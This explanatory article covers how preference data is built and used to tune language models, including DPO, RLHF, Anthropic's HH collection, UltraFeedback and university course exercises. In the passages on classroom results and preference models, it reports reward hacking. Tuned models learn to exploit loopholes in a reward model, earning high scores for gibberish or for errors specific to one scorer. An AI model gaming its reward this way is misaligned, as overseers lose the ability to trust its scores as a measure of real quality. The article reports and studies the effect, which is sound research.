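# Preference data for language models: classroom datasets, large synthetic collections and on-policy generation

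## What is a preference dataset, and how does training on one change a model?

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts for a language model, each with two responses, one of which is marked as better. Developers first pretrain a chat model on a very large body of text, then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train it to imitate example responses. Preference tuning usually comes next. The term covers any training that uses pairs of responses to make a model favour one kind of response over another.

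Comparisons are popular because they are easier to get than good answers. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, that it is far easier for both people and models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. *RL Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, a Stanford course project handout, gives the example that grading an essay is hard, but picking the weaker of two often isn't.

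Courses and tutorials mostly teach preference tuning on small or old datasets. Documented production pipelines use hundreds of thousands of pairs, with responses from many models or from the model being trained. A judge model or a simple rule ranks the responses. The training formula is often the same in both settings, so the data is an obvious candidate to explain differences in the result.

### One pair, and the four choices behind it

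Here is a preference pair, shortened from an example that Lambert gives:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Write a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g |
| Chosen response | "Golden swimmer, circling slow, Gleaming scales in water's glow…" |
| Rejected response | "In circles bright, the goldfish glides, A spark of sun…" |

OpenAI's GPT-4.5-Preview wrote both poems. Lambert gave it the letter rule for the first but not for the second. The prompt in the finished pair includes the rule, so the first poem could be marked as preferred without anyone reading either one.

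"Chosen" means only that a response was preferred to the other one in its pair. Both responses can be wrong, or both right, and a model can still learn from the comparison. The pair also doesn't record why one response was preferred. The goldfish poems differ in their first letters, but the rejected one is also about ten words longer and has a stanza break, and training acts on all of these differences. Over thousands of pairs made the same way, the accidental differences should mostly cancel out, unless the method itself keeps producing one of them.

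The provenance of a preference dataset consists of four choices: who supplies the prompts, who writes the responses, who judges them, and which rule pairs them. In the goldfish example, a person wrote the prompt and one model wrote both responses. No judge was needed, because the way the responses were produced determined their ranking. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) took their chat prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. The model they were tuning wrote the responses, a second model scored them, and the team paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. For mathematics problems, they replaced the scoring model with a program that checks the final answer, and paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one. Problems whose responses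 were all correct or all incorrect produced no pair.

Pairing the best and worst of several responses gives the widest quality gap between chosen and rejected. According to Lambert, UltraFeedback, a large synthetic collection, and the datasets derived from it instead pair the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one. Under either rule, the final record usually omits the size of the gap. Even when human annotators mark how strongly they prefer one response on an eight-point scale, as they did in early work at Anthropic, training uses only which response they preferred.

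### From imitation to comparison

SFT is the simplest place to start with the formulas. It adjusts the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an example response, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes exactly $y$ when given $x$. $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the dataset, and log for the natural logarithm. A model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The loss falls as the example responses become more probable, and the formula has no term for bad responses.

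Using comparisons takes some assumption about how quality turns into wins. Most work borrows one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden score $r$, and the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(d), \qquad \text{where } d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

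The symbol $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of beating the other. A response that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance.

A reward model is a network that learns these scores from pairs. Write $y_w$ for the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser). Training then minimises

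$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $r_\phi$ is the score from the network and $\phi$ its adjustable numbers. A pair with equal scores costs 0.69. The cost drops to 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and climbs to 2.13 when it trails by 2.

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model and then tune the language model to score highly on it. They subtract a penalty from the score for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A setting called β (beta) controls the size of the penalty. This procedure works, but it requires an extra model and constant sampling from the language model.

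Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution to the RLHF problem, in which the best model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the score gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts one score from the other. What remains is β times the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. Write $g_\theta(x,y)$ for that logarithm, $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Putting it into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

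$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[g_\theta(x,y_w) - g_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The first $g_\theta$ measures how much more probable the chosen response has become since training began, on a logarithmic scale, and the second measures the same for the rejected response. The loss falls as the first increases relative to the second. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

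A smaller β allows more change because the probabilities must shift further to reach the same confidence. Suppose training has made the chosen response ten times as probable as before and the rejected one a tenth as probable, a hundredfold shift in their ratio. This gives 99% confidence that the chosen response wins at β = 1, but only 61% at β = 0.1, so at the smaller β training continues to increase the shift.

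Training also depends only on the gap between the two responses' probabilities, so the chosen response can become less probable as long as the rejected one falls further. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) found that token probabilities generally fell after DPO.

### On-policy, off-policy and online

Reinforcement-learning researchers call the model being trained the "policy". On-policy data contains responses from that model or a recent checkpoint (a saved earlier version) of it, while off-policy data contains responses from other models or from people. Online training samples and judges new responses as it runs, while offline training uses pairs prepared beforehand.

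"On-policy" and "off-policy" describe who wrote the responses, while "online" and "offline" describe when they were judged. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two. Its method samples two responses from the current model at every step, which makes the data on-policy, and immediately asks a judge model which is better, which makes the training online.

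Data can be on-policy without training being online if the model being trained generates all the responses before training begins. The original DPO paper's recipe is to sample two responses per prompt from the reference model, collect preference labels, and train on the resulting fixed set. Students following Stanford's handout do the same for Countdown, an arithmetic game. They sample two answers from their SFT model, score both with a rule, discard ties, and run DPO on the remaining pairs.

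Preference data collected before training goes stale as the model changes. Guo and colleagues distinguish two mismatches between the data and the model: an initial one, when another model wrote the responses, and a gradual one, as the model in training moves away from where it started. On-policy data collected before training removes only the first. Lanchantin and colleagues vary the number of training updates between refreshes of the model copy that writes the responses. They tested fully online training, which refreshes the copy after every update, offline training, which never refreshes it, and intervals of 5, 10 and 100 updates. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) makes the same distinction formally. In offline training, every response comes from the starting model, while in online training, each round's responses come from the model fitted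 to all earlier rounds.

Writers use "online" and "on-policy" inconsistently. *BPO* (2024) treats on-policy learning as a special case of online learning, so the fixed Countdown set would not count as on-policy. Lambert uses "on-policy" more loosely for preference data, to include responses from the current family of models. *Humanline* (2025) shortens "online on-policy" to "online" and "offline off-policy" to "offline", saying this follows the literature. When online training is reported to beat offline training, readers should therefore check whether the experimenters changed when the responses were generated, what generated them, or both.

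### How frequencies in the data set the ideal model

The DPO loss does not show directly what a given dataset will do to a model. A theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), by Pan, Cai and colleagues, comes closer. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be how often response $y$ appears among the chosen responses to a prompt, and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ how often it appears among the rejected ones. If chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from these two distributions, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

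$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to": compute the right-hand side for every response, then rescale so that the results add up to one.

Comparing two responses, A and B, shows why. If chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, A beats B with frequency $\pi_w(A)\,\pi_l(B)$, and B beats A with frequency $\pi_w(B)\,\pi_l(A)$. The loss is lowest when the model's odds that A beats B match the odds in the data. The odds in the data are A's ratio of chosen to rejected frequency divided by B's, so each response's DPO score must equal the logarithm of its own ratio, up to a constant. Dividing by β and exponentiating gives the formula. The argument does not use Bradley and Terry's assumption about hidden scores.

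Suppose a model can respond to a question with a short answer, a long answer, or one with invented facts. The first four columns of figures below are inputs, and the last three follow from the theorem.

| Answer type | Reference model | Among chosen | Among rejected | Chosen ÷ rejected | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.80 | 46.6% | 30.9% | 0.1% |
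| Long | 30% | 50% | 30% | 1.67 | 48.5% | 67.1% | 99.9% |
| Invented | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.50 | 4.9% | 2.0% | under 0.001% |

At β = 1, multiplying each reference share by its ratio gives 0.48, 0.50 and 0.05. Dividing each of these by their total, 1.03, gives the shares in the table. The calculation for β = 0.5 squares the ratios first, and the one for β = 0.1 raises them to the tenth power.

Preference training makes short answers less common, even though they make up 40% of the chosen responses, because they make up an even larger share of the rejected ones. A model trained with SFT to imitate the chosen responses perfectly would still invent facts 10% of the time, because invented answers make up 10% of those responses. DPO at β = 1 roughly halves that share, because invented answers are rejected twice as often as they are chosen.

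In the β = 0.1 column, the ideal model writes almost only long responses, even though just half of the chosen responses were long. This is an ordinary setting, since Pan and colleagues put common practice between 0.03 and 0.1. The effect is so large because β = 0.1 raises a ratio to the tenth power, which turns a modest 5 to 3 into about 165 to 1. The formula doesn't include the reason long responses were preferred, so the ideal model is the same whether they won because they were more accurate or because the judge was biased toward length.

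The reference model still matters because the probability it gives a response multiplies everything else. A response it would never write keeps a probability of zero, however often that response is preferred. When the rejected responses come from the reference model itself and β is 1, the reference and rejected terms cancel, and the ideal model reproduces the distribution of chosen responses. Pan and colleagues take this as one sign that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, a claim they also test by experiment.

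Independence is a strong assumption. In most datasets a judge looks at two responses and picks one, so which response loses depends on which one it was up against. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, prove a version that works pair by pair and does without it:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \times \left(\frac{p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)}{p(y_l \succ y_w \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

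In the example, long beats short in 25% of draws and short beats long in 12%, so the odds are about 2.1 to 1. At β = 1, the ratio of long to short answers therefore goes from 1:2 to just over 1:1, which agrees with the table. This version requires the odds to be consistent with each other. If long beats short at 2 to 1 and short beats invented at 2 to 1, a single model can match all three odds only if long beats invented at 4 to 1.

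### Why real training stops short of the ideal

Both results assume three conditions that don't hold in practice: unlimited training data, a model that can represent any set of probabilities, and training that continues until the loss can fall no further.

The version of UltraFeedback that Liu and colleagues used has about 64,000 examples, each with an instruction and a single pair of responses. One comparison is too little data to estimate how often one response would be preferred to the other. The chosen response won the only comparison, so its observed odds of winning are infinite, and the loss keeps falling as long as the gap between the two responses keeps widening. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that with too few comparisons the DPO optimum is undefined and the pull towards the reference model fails. The change in the model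 is then limited largely by the end of training, typically after two or three passes over the data at a low learning rate.

DPO still works on such data, probably because a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt and so cannot treat each one separately. Thousands of single pairs together act something like comparisons between the answer types in the example, such as long against short or polite against curt. The relevant frequencies are then those of such features across the whole dataset.

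This sharing can make a model worse. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose true scores are 2, 3 and 1. The model starts with equal probabilities and has a single adjustable number. Raising it multiplies the weight of the first response by some factor and divides the weight of the second by the same factor. If most of the pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO raises the number to fit those pairs. This lowers the probability of the second response, the best of the three, and the average score ends up lower than before training, even though the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and there is plenty of data. Real models have billions of adjustable numbers, so the example proves only that such reversals are possible, and that the mix of comparisons in a dataset can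 matter as well as their accuracy.

Liu and colleagues used DPO with β = 0.1 to tune a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, then tested it on held-out pairs. The model gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in 43.5% of these pairs before DPO and 49.5% after, still no better than chance. Yet in 71.8% of the pairs, the chosen response had become more probable relative to the rejected one. Training usually moved the model in the right direction, but seldom far enough to reverse its original ranking. The frequency ratio is therefore a fair guide to the direction of a model's change but a poor one to its size.

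Lowering β moved the model further, as the formula predicts. The Mistral model ranked 60.5% of the held-back pairs correctly at β = 0.01 and 70.4% at 0.005. Liu and colleagues also measured the quality of its writing by its length-controlled win rate, which is how often a judge model prefers its responses to a baseline's after a correction for length. This rate rose from 14.0% at β = 0.1 to 16.3% at 0.01, then fell to 12.4% at 0.005. A second model, Tulu 2, peaked at β = 0.02 and degenerated at 0.005.

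## What data do classroom exercises use, and what do their results show?

Introductory work on preference tuning often uses either film-review continuations ranked by a sentiment classifier or Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") collection, in which people rank a chatbot's replies. In their original form, the film-review set in the DPO paper has 150,000 pairs and HH has about 160,000, more than twice the 64,000 in the version of UltraFeedback that Liu and colleagues used. Size becomes an issue mainly when a course cuts the data to fit a student's budget. Both datasets differ from production data more in who wrote the responses and how they were judged than in size.

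### Film reviews with a known reward

Rafailov and colleagues built a test for DPO from a public collection of film reviews from the website IMDb. The prompt is the first 2 to 8 tokens of a review, and the model has to continue it in a positive tone.

To build the pairs, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, on IMDb reviews and sampled four continuations from it for each of 25,000 openings. A ready-made sentiment classifier based on the language model RoBERTa scored how positive each continuation was. Four continuations make six pairs, and the higher-scoring text in each pair became the chosen response. The best of the four is chosen three times and the worst is rejected three times. The 150,000 pairs therefore carry the same information as 25,000 rankings of four texts each.

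DPO starts from the model that wrote the continuations and also uses it as the reference model. The task is narrow, but its pairs are therefore on-policy when training begins.

It also has a reward that anyone can compute, because the classifier's score is treated as the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore plot the reward each model earned against its KL divergence from the reference model. KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses written by the trained model, and it measures how far training has moved the model. They made 22 training runs with several methods and settings, and tested each model every 100 steps. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat a version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, that received the classifier's true scores instead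 of a reward model's estimates.

That is good evidence that DPO optimises efficiently but weak evidence about preferences, because the same classifier labels the training pairs and grades the finished model. If the model learns to use stock phrases that the classifier scores highly, its reward goes up, and this counts as success in the experiment.

The labels are also more consistent than human ones. A continuation that the classifier rates 51% positive is always preferred to one rated 50%, just as 99% is always preferred to 1%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, either of two closely rated continuations could be preferred. With perfectly consistent labels and unlimited data, the ideal DPO model would put all its probability on the most positive continuation, whatever the value of β.

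The task is better suited to comparing training formulas, since the data and the true reward stay fixed. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) uses it this way, with a GPT-2 model and a sentiment classifier. A new loss function called LRML earned more reward than DPO, with less KL divergence, at β values of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.5 and 1, both methods tended to move further from the reference model and earn less reward, although in theory a larger β keeps a model closer. Students who get irregular curves have therefore not necessarily made a mistake. Using smaller models can also cause problems. Rafailov and colleagues chose larger models than the default ones because the defaults wrote poor text and gave somewhat inaccurate rewards.

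### How Anthropic collected HH

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers produced the HH data. They typed messages to a chat model, and at each turn the interface showed them two replies. They picked one, and the conversation continued from it. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

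In the helpfulness version of the job, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming version, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more *harmful* reply, so the rejected reply is the better one for training. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, since a refusal is usually harmless but often unhelpful. A preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. Two students who load different HH files may therefore teach their models opposite lessons about refusals.

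The data came in three batches:

| Batch | What wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harm comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | An early chat model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection-sampled | The same model, with a preference model picking the best of usually 16 attempts | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A series of RLHF models, updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | none |

These add up to 162,000 comparisons, though Rafailov and colleagues put the total at 170,000. Nearly all the replies came from models with 52 billion parameters. A few were partly written by people, because some workers could edit replies during the online phase. The edited text counted as better than the original. Edits account for less than 10% of the online batch.

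The last batch was online for Anthropic because its own models kept changing as the comparisons came in. But a student who trains a different model on it gets fixed, off-policy pairs, like those in the other two batches.

Rafailov and colleagues had the same problem, because the model that wrote the replies wasn't available to them. They first fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model, to imitate the chosen replies, and used the result as their reference model. This makes the model more likely to write such replies, but the replies are still not on-policy. They then ran DPO and had GPT-4 compare the model's replies with the chosen replies in HH's test set. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the chosen replies. It did about as well as sampling 128 replies and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. But they asked GPT-4 only which reply was more helpful,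 and 27% of the comparisons in HH are about harm, so the result is weak evidence about that part of the data.

### What the labels in HH are worth

Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped the resulting variety would make the data as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. The instructions were more specific about invented facts. In one example, a user asked what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. A reply that named a price of $317 was "terrible" because the model couldn't know the price, while one that admitted this and gave a rough estimate was great. Longer instructions told workers to fact-check specific claims, but the researchers didn't expect them to check much. Workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

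The workforce was small, and at one stage about 20 people supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers selected workers by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, without testing their labels for agreement. They dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest possible preference.

When the researchers later labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They called this poor by the standards of similar projects. They also suspected that the sample was unlucky, since their preference model did several points worse on it than on the full test set. A sample of 320 has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Because the figure compares researchers with crowdworkers, it doesn't measure how often two crowdworkers would agree.

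It is tempting to read 63% agreement as 37% wrong labels. That follows only if the researchers were always right. Suppose instead that every pair has a better reply and that both groups find it equally often, making their mistakes independently. If each is right with probability $p$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.63$$

This gives $p \approx 0.75$, or one wrong label in four. The agreement rate would be the same if 74% of the pairs were toss-ups, on which people agree half the time, and the other 26% were so clear that everyone agreed. In that case, hardly any labels would be wrong, but many would be uninformative.

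Agreement between judges depends heavily on how different the two responses are. In a separate study of summaries, Rafailov and colleagues compared several models with a common opponent. Two judges agreed on 65% of comparisons for a model whose summaries people preferred 58% of the time, and on 87% for a much worse model that won only 17% of the time. Similarly, when Bai and colleagues had workers review each other's conversations, those who raised harder topics tended to get lower agreement scores. HH often pairs two replies from the same model, so many of its comparisons are likely to be close. Its agreement rate therefore probably reflects both how close the replies are in quality and how carefully people judged them.

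Noisy labels limit how accurate a model can appear when it is scored against them. If three in four labels are right, a reward model that always picked the better reply would score only 75%.

### What students do with the data

In *Assignment 7* of Carnegie Mellon's course on language-model systems, students build the older RLHF pipeline on part of HH. Stanford CS336's *CS336 Assignment 5 Supplement (alignment)* (2025) covers DPO on HH, with a much larger model. Stanford's CS224R is the source of the Countdown exercise described earlier, and its project handout pairs that exercise with UltraFeedback, the large synthetic collection.

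| Exercise | Model that students tune | Preference data | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment 7 | GPT-2 | Up to 10,000 HH samples, used to train a reward model | Reward model reaches 60% validation accuracy; GPT-2's reward then rises |
| CS336 supplement | Llama 3.1 8B | HH, first turns only | No threshold; students report results on four benchmarks |
| CS224R, chat | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | UltraFeedback | 60% win rate |
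| CS224R, Countdown | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Pairs sampled from the student's own SFT model | Score of 0.3, and better than the SFT model |

The CS336 exercise most resembles how a small laboratory might have worked in 2023. Students fine-tune the base model on about 200,000 chat examples plus some safety data. They combine four HH files and keep only the conversations in which the human wrote a single message. At about four comparisons per conversation, this probably leaves around 40,000 of the 162,000 comparisons. Before training, students read three helpfulness pairs and three harmlessness pairs and write down whether they agree with the annotators. They train for one pass with β = 0.1, holding back about 200 pairs for validation.

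Limited computing budgets explain some of these choices. The supervised step alone takes 24 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, and costs $50 to $80 at the hourly prices Stanford CS336 (2025) listed that June. CS224R gave each student $100 in computing credit for the whole course.

Courses are also shifting from preference pairs to rewards that a program can check. In Stanford's CS336, the DPO part was optional in 2025 and remained an optional second part in spring 2026, when the main assignment was reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. CS224R also kept Countdown that spring. ba144220 (2026) published a student model, *cs224r-default-project-rloo*, that learned the game by online reinforcement learning after SFT, with no mention of preference pairs. But Li's *Adaptive Curriculum Learning for RLOO on Countdown*, a student report probably from the same edition, describes a default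 sequence that still has a preference step in the middle. That step uses IPO, a relative of DPO whose loss targets a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever wider one. Students in CSE 5525 (2026) train a model of about a billion parameters with SFT and then a method such as DPO or reinforcement learning, and analyse where the second stage helps and where it hurts.

### What rising scores show

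Students in the Carnegie Mellon exercise train DistilBERT, a small text-reading model, as the reward model, and then use PPO to train GPT-2 to score highly on it. HH's noisy labels make the 60% threshold more demanding than it looks for a choice between two replies. After PPO, students should see the average reward rise, for instance from −0.5 to +0.5. This rise is only the reward model's estimate of the improvement, and the grade doesn't depend on whether a person would agree. Course staff warn that gibberish may get high rewards, because GPT-2 learns to exploit loopholes in the reward model.

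A student who passes has shown that the ranking loss works and that reinforcement learning can raise a score. The gibberish is also a useful result, because it shows where the reward model is unreliable. DistilBERT was trained on replies by 52-billion-parameter models, which included nothing like GPT-2's stranger output, so its scores for such text mean little.

Reward models at Anthropic's scale had the same weakness. Bai and colleagues took preference models trained only on model-written text and tested them on a question about how US presidential elections work, with two replies written by researchers. One reply admitted to not knowing the answer. The models strongly favoured the other, which was long and confident but contained errors, such as the claim that there are 270 electors.

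In a more systematic test, the team split the HH data in half, trained a preference model on each half, and tuned a language model against the first while scoring it with the second. The two scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples, then the first model's scores rose above the second's. This suggests that the language model was exploiting errors specific to the first model. Larger preference models were harder to exploit. DistilBERT is small, so a classroom run with it demonstrates a real problem but probably exaggerates how quickly it appears.

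The handout for the CS336 exercise describes validation accuracy as the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward model, but counts a pair as correct when the tuned model gives the chosen reply a higher probability than the rejected one. This measure leaves out the reference model, so it doesn't show how training changed the two probabilities. By this measure, the Mistral model that Liu and colleagues tuned was still no better than chance after DPO. A student who uses it might conclude that training has failed even when, for most pairs, it has raised the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. With 200 validation pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so small differences between checkpoints mean little.

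The benchmarks in that exercise are more informative because none reuses HH's labels. Students compare the model before and after DPO on AlpacaEval, where a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judges each version's answers against GPT-4 Turbo's, with and without a correction for length. They also test the model on requests for harmful help, school mathematics and general knowledge. They use the last two tests to check for an "alignment tax", a loss of ability caused by preference training.

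Bai and colleagues found that this tax depends on model size. RLHF made their small models worse on a wide range of tasks, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved at answering without examples in the prompt. They warned that work on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about larger ones. All the course models here have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

CS224R also uses a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia to compare the student's model with Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct, the developer's own chat version of the same base model. To reach a 60% win rate, students have to beat a professionally tuned model of equal size, as scored by the reward model. The procedure doesn't correct for length, so longer answers could account for some of the wins. In Countdown, a program checks the arithmetic, which leaves less room for doubt. But the score also includes credit for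 putting the answer in a readable format, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean that the model solved 30% of the puzzles.

### Why these exercises say little about the data

Most of these comparisons are between a tuned model and either the same model before tuning or a fixed opponent. They can show that training on a particular dataset helped, but not whether another dataset would have helped more, because nobody trains the same model on a second dataset. If a CS336 student finds that DPO on HH barely improves Llama's answers, the cause could be the noisy labels, the age of the replies, the number of pairs, or β.

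CS224R students train one model on synthetic off-policy pairs and on pairs they generated themselves, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy data. The synthetic pairs teach chat and the students' own pairs teach Countdown, an arithmetic task. A model ranked the chat pairs, a rule ranked the Countdown pairs, and the two tasks are scored on different scales. If DPO works better on Countdown, on-policy data is only one possible reason. Students can study the question properly in the open-ended half of the project, where the suggested topics include synthetic data and how far training can rely on older samples.

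The teaching staff acknowledge some of these limits. Sharma (2026), one of the inventors of DPO, notes in the CS224R lecture *The Post-Training Frontier* that the method does not use online data. Sharma also describes human preferences as unreliable and models of those preferences as even less reliable.

The history of DPO suggests that the choice of data deserves its own experiment. The DPO paper published the loss in May 2023, with good results on film reviews, summaries and HH. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says people took until about the autumn to find the right data and settings. Chat models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made the method popular. Lambert's account doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the settings.

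## How is a large synthetic collection such as UltraFeedback built, and does it train better models?

UltraFeedback is a collection of prompts, model-written responses and GPT-4 scores that a team led from Tsinghua University released in 2023. At the time, most public preference datasets were small or covered a single task, such as summarising, because people had to label them. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 as the labeller instead. The collection became a standard training set for DPO, and other researchers have compared it with HH by tuning the same model on each.

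### From prompts to scores

UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts come from six public sources. FLAN, which covers many language-processing tasks, and ShareGPT, which contains conversations that people had with ChatGPT, together supplied about two-thirds. For most of FLAN, UltraFeedback used only 10 prompts per task to keep the sample varied. Evol-Instruct, which contains instructions that a model had rewritten to be harder, and UltraChat, which contains synthetic conversations, supplied about 10,000 prompts each. The remaining 3,000 or so came from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite false answers, and FalseQA, whose questions rest on false premises.

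Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, responded to each prompt, producing 255,864 responses in total. The pool ranged from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard down to Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. Ten of the 17 models belong to the Llama family. UltraFeedback deliberately includes several sizes of some of them, because a reward model could learn to reward a style instead of quality if all the responses in that style came from strong models. Llama 2 Chat, for example, writes in much the same style at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, but the content gets better with size.

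Each response also had its own system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message. It might tell the model to admit uncertainty, or to end by stating its confidence as a percentage. The researchers wrote one prompt for each aspect of behaviour they cared about, then had GPT-4 write ten more like it.

GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Truthfulness means getting the facts right, while honesty means expressing as much confidence as the answer deserves. Each request covered one aspect and showed GPT-4 all four responses together, so that it would apply the same standard to each. The request also described what each score meant. For instruction-following, a 1 was for an irrelevant response and a 5 for one that met every requirement. GPT-4 gave just over a million scores in total and had to give a reason for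 each.

In separate requests, GPT-4 acted as a tutor. It read one response at a time, wrote a critique with suggestions for improvement, and gave an overall score from 1 to 10. UltraFeedback therefore contains two measures of each response's quality, and they often conflict.

GPT-4 did not always favour its own responses or those of the larger models. When a user asked about the best time to take vitamin D, GPT-4 gave its own response 4 for instruction-following because the response could have been more detailed. It gave 5 to longer responses from Llama 2 70B Chat and the much smaller UltraLM-13B.

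### One prompt, four responses and one pair

Suppose a user writes, "The leaves on my tomato plants are turning yellow. Give me exactly three likely causes." This prompt and the table below are invented, but the steps match the real pipeline.

| Model | System prompt asks for | Response | Instructions | Truth | Honesty | Help | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Helpfulness | Three causes, with a sign to look for in each case | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
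| Llama 2 13B Chat | Honesty | Six causes, well explained | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Alpaca-7B | Truthfulness | Three causes, a few words each | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Pythia-12B | Stated confidence | Repeats the question, then drifts off | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.50 |

DPO needs pairs, so the four scored responses have to be reduced to one chosen and one rejected. *Zephyr* (2023), a paper about a chat model from Hugging Face, introduced the "binarized" version that most later work uses. The chosen response is the one with the highest mean score, and the rejected one is picked at random from the other three. *Zephyr* uses a random response rather than the lowest-scoring one to make the pairs more varied and the training task harder.

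In the example, GPT-3.5 Turbo's response is always the chosen one, but what a model learns depends on which other response is drawn as the rejected one. The chosen response is shorter than Llama's, which lists six causes, and keeps to the number requested. It is longer and more useful than Alpaca's, and better than Pythia's in almost every respect. The same prompt could therefore teach a model to write less, to write more, or just to answer the question.

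The film-review set described earlier uses all six comparisons that four responses allow, but the binarized version of UltraFeedback keeps only one per prompt, so half of the responses go unused. Cui and colleagues had 340,025 comparisons for training their own reward model, out of a possible 383,802. The rest were presumably ties. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs for the binarized version, less than a fifth of the number Cui and colleagues had. DPO also doesn't use the critiques or the gap between the two responses' scores.

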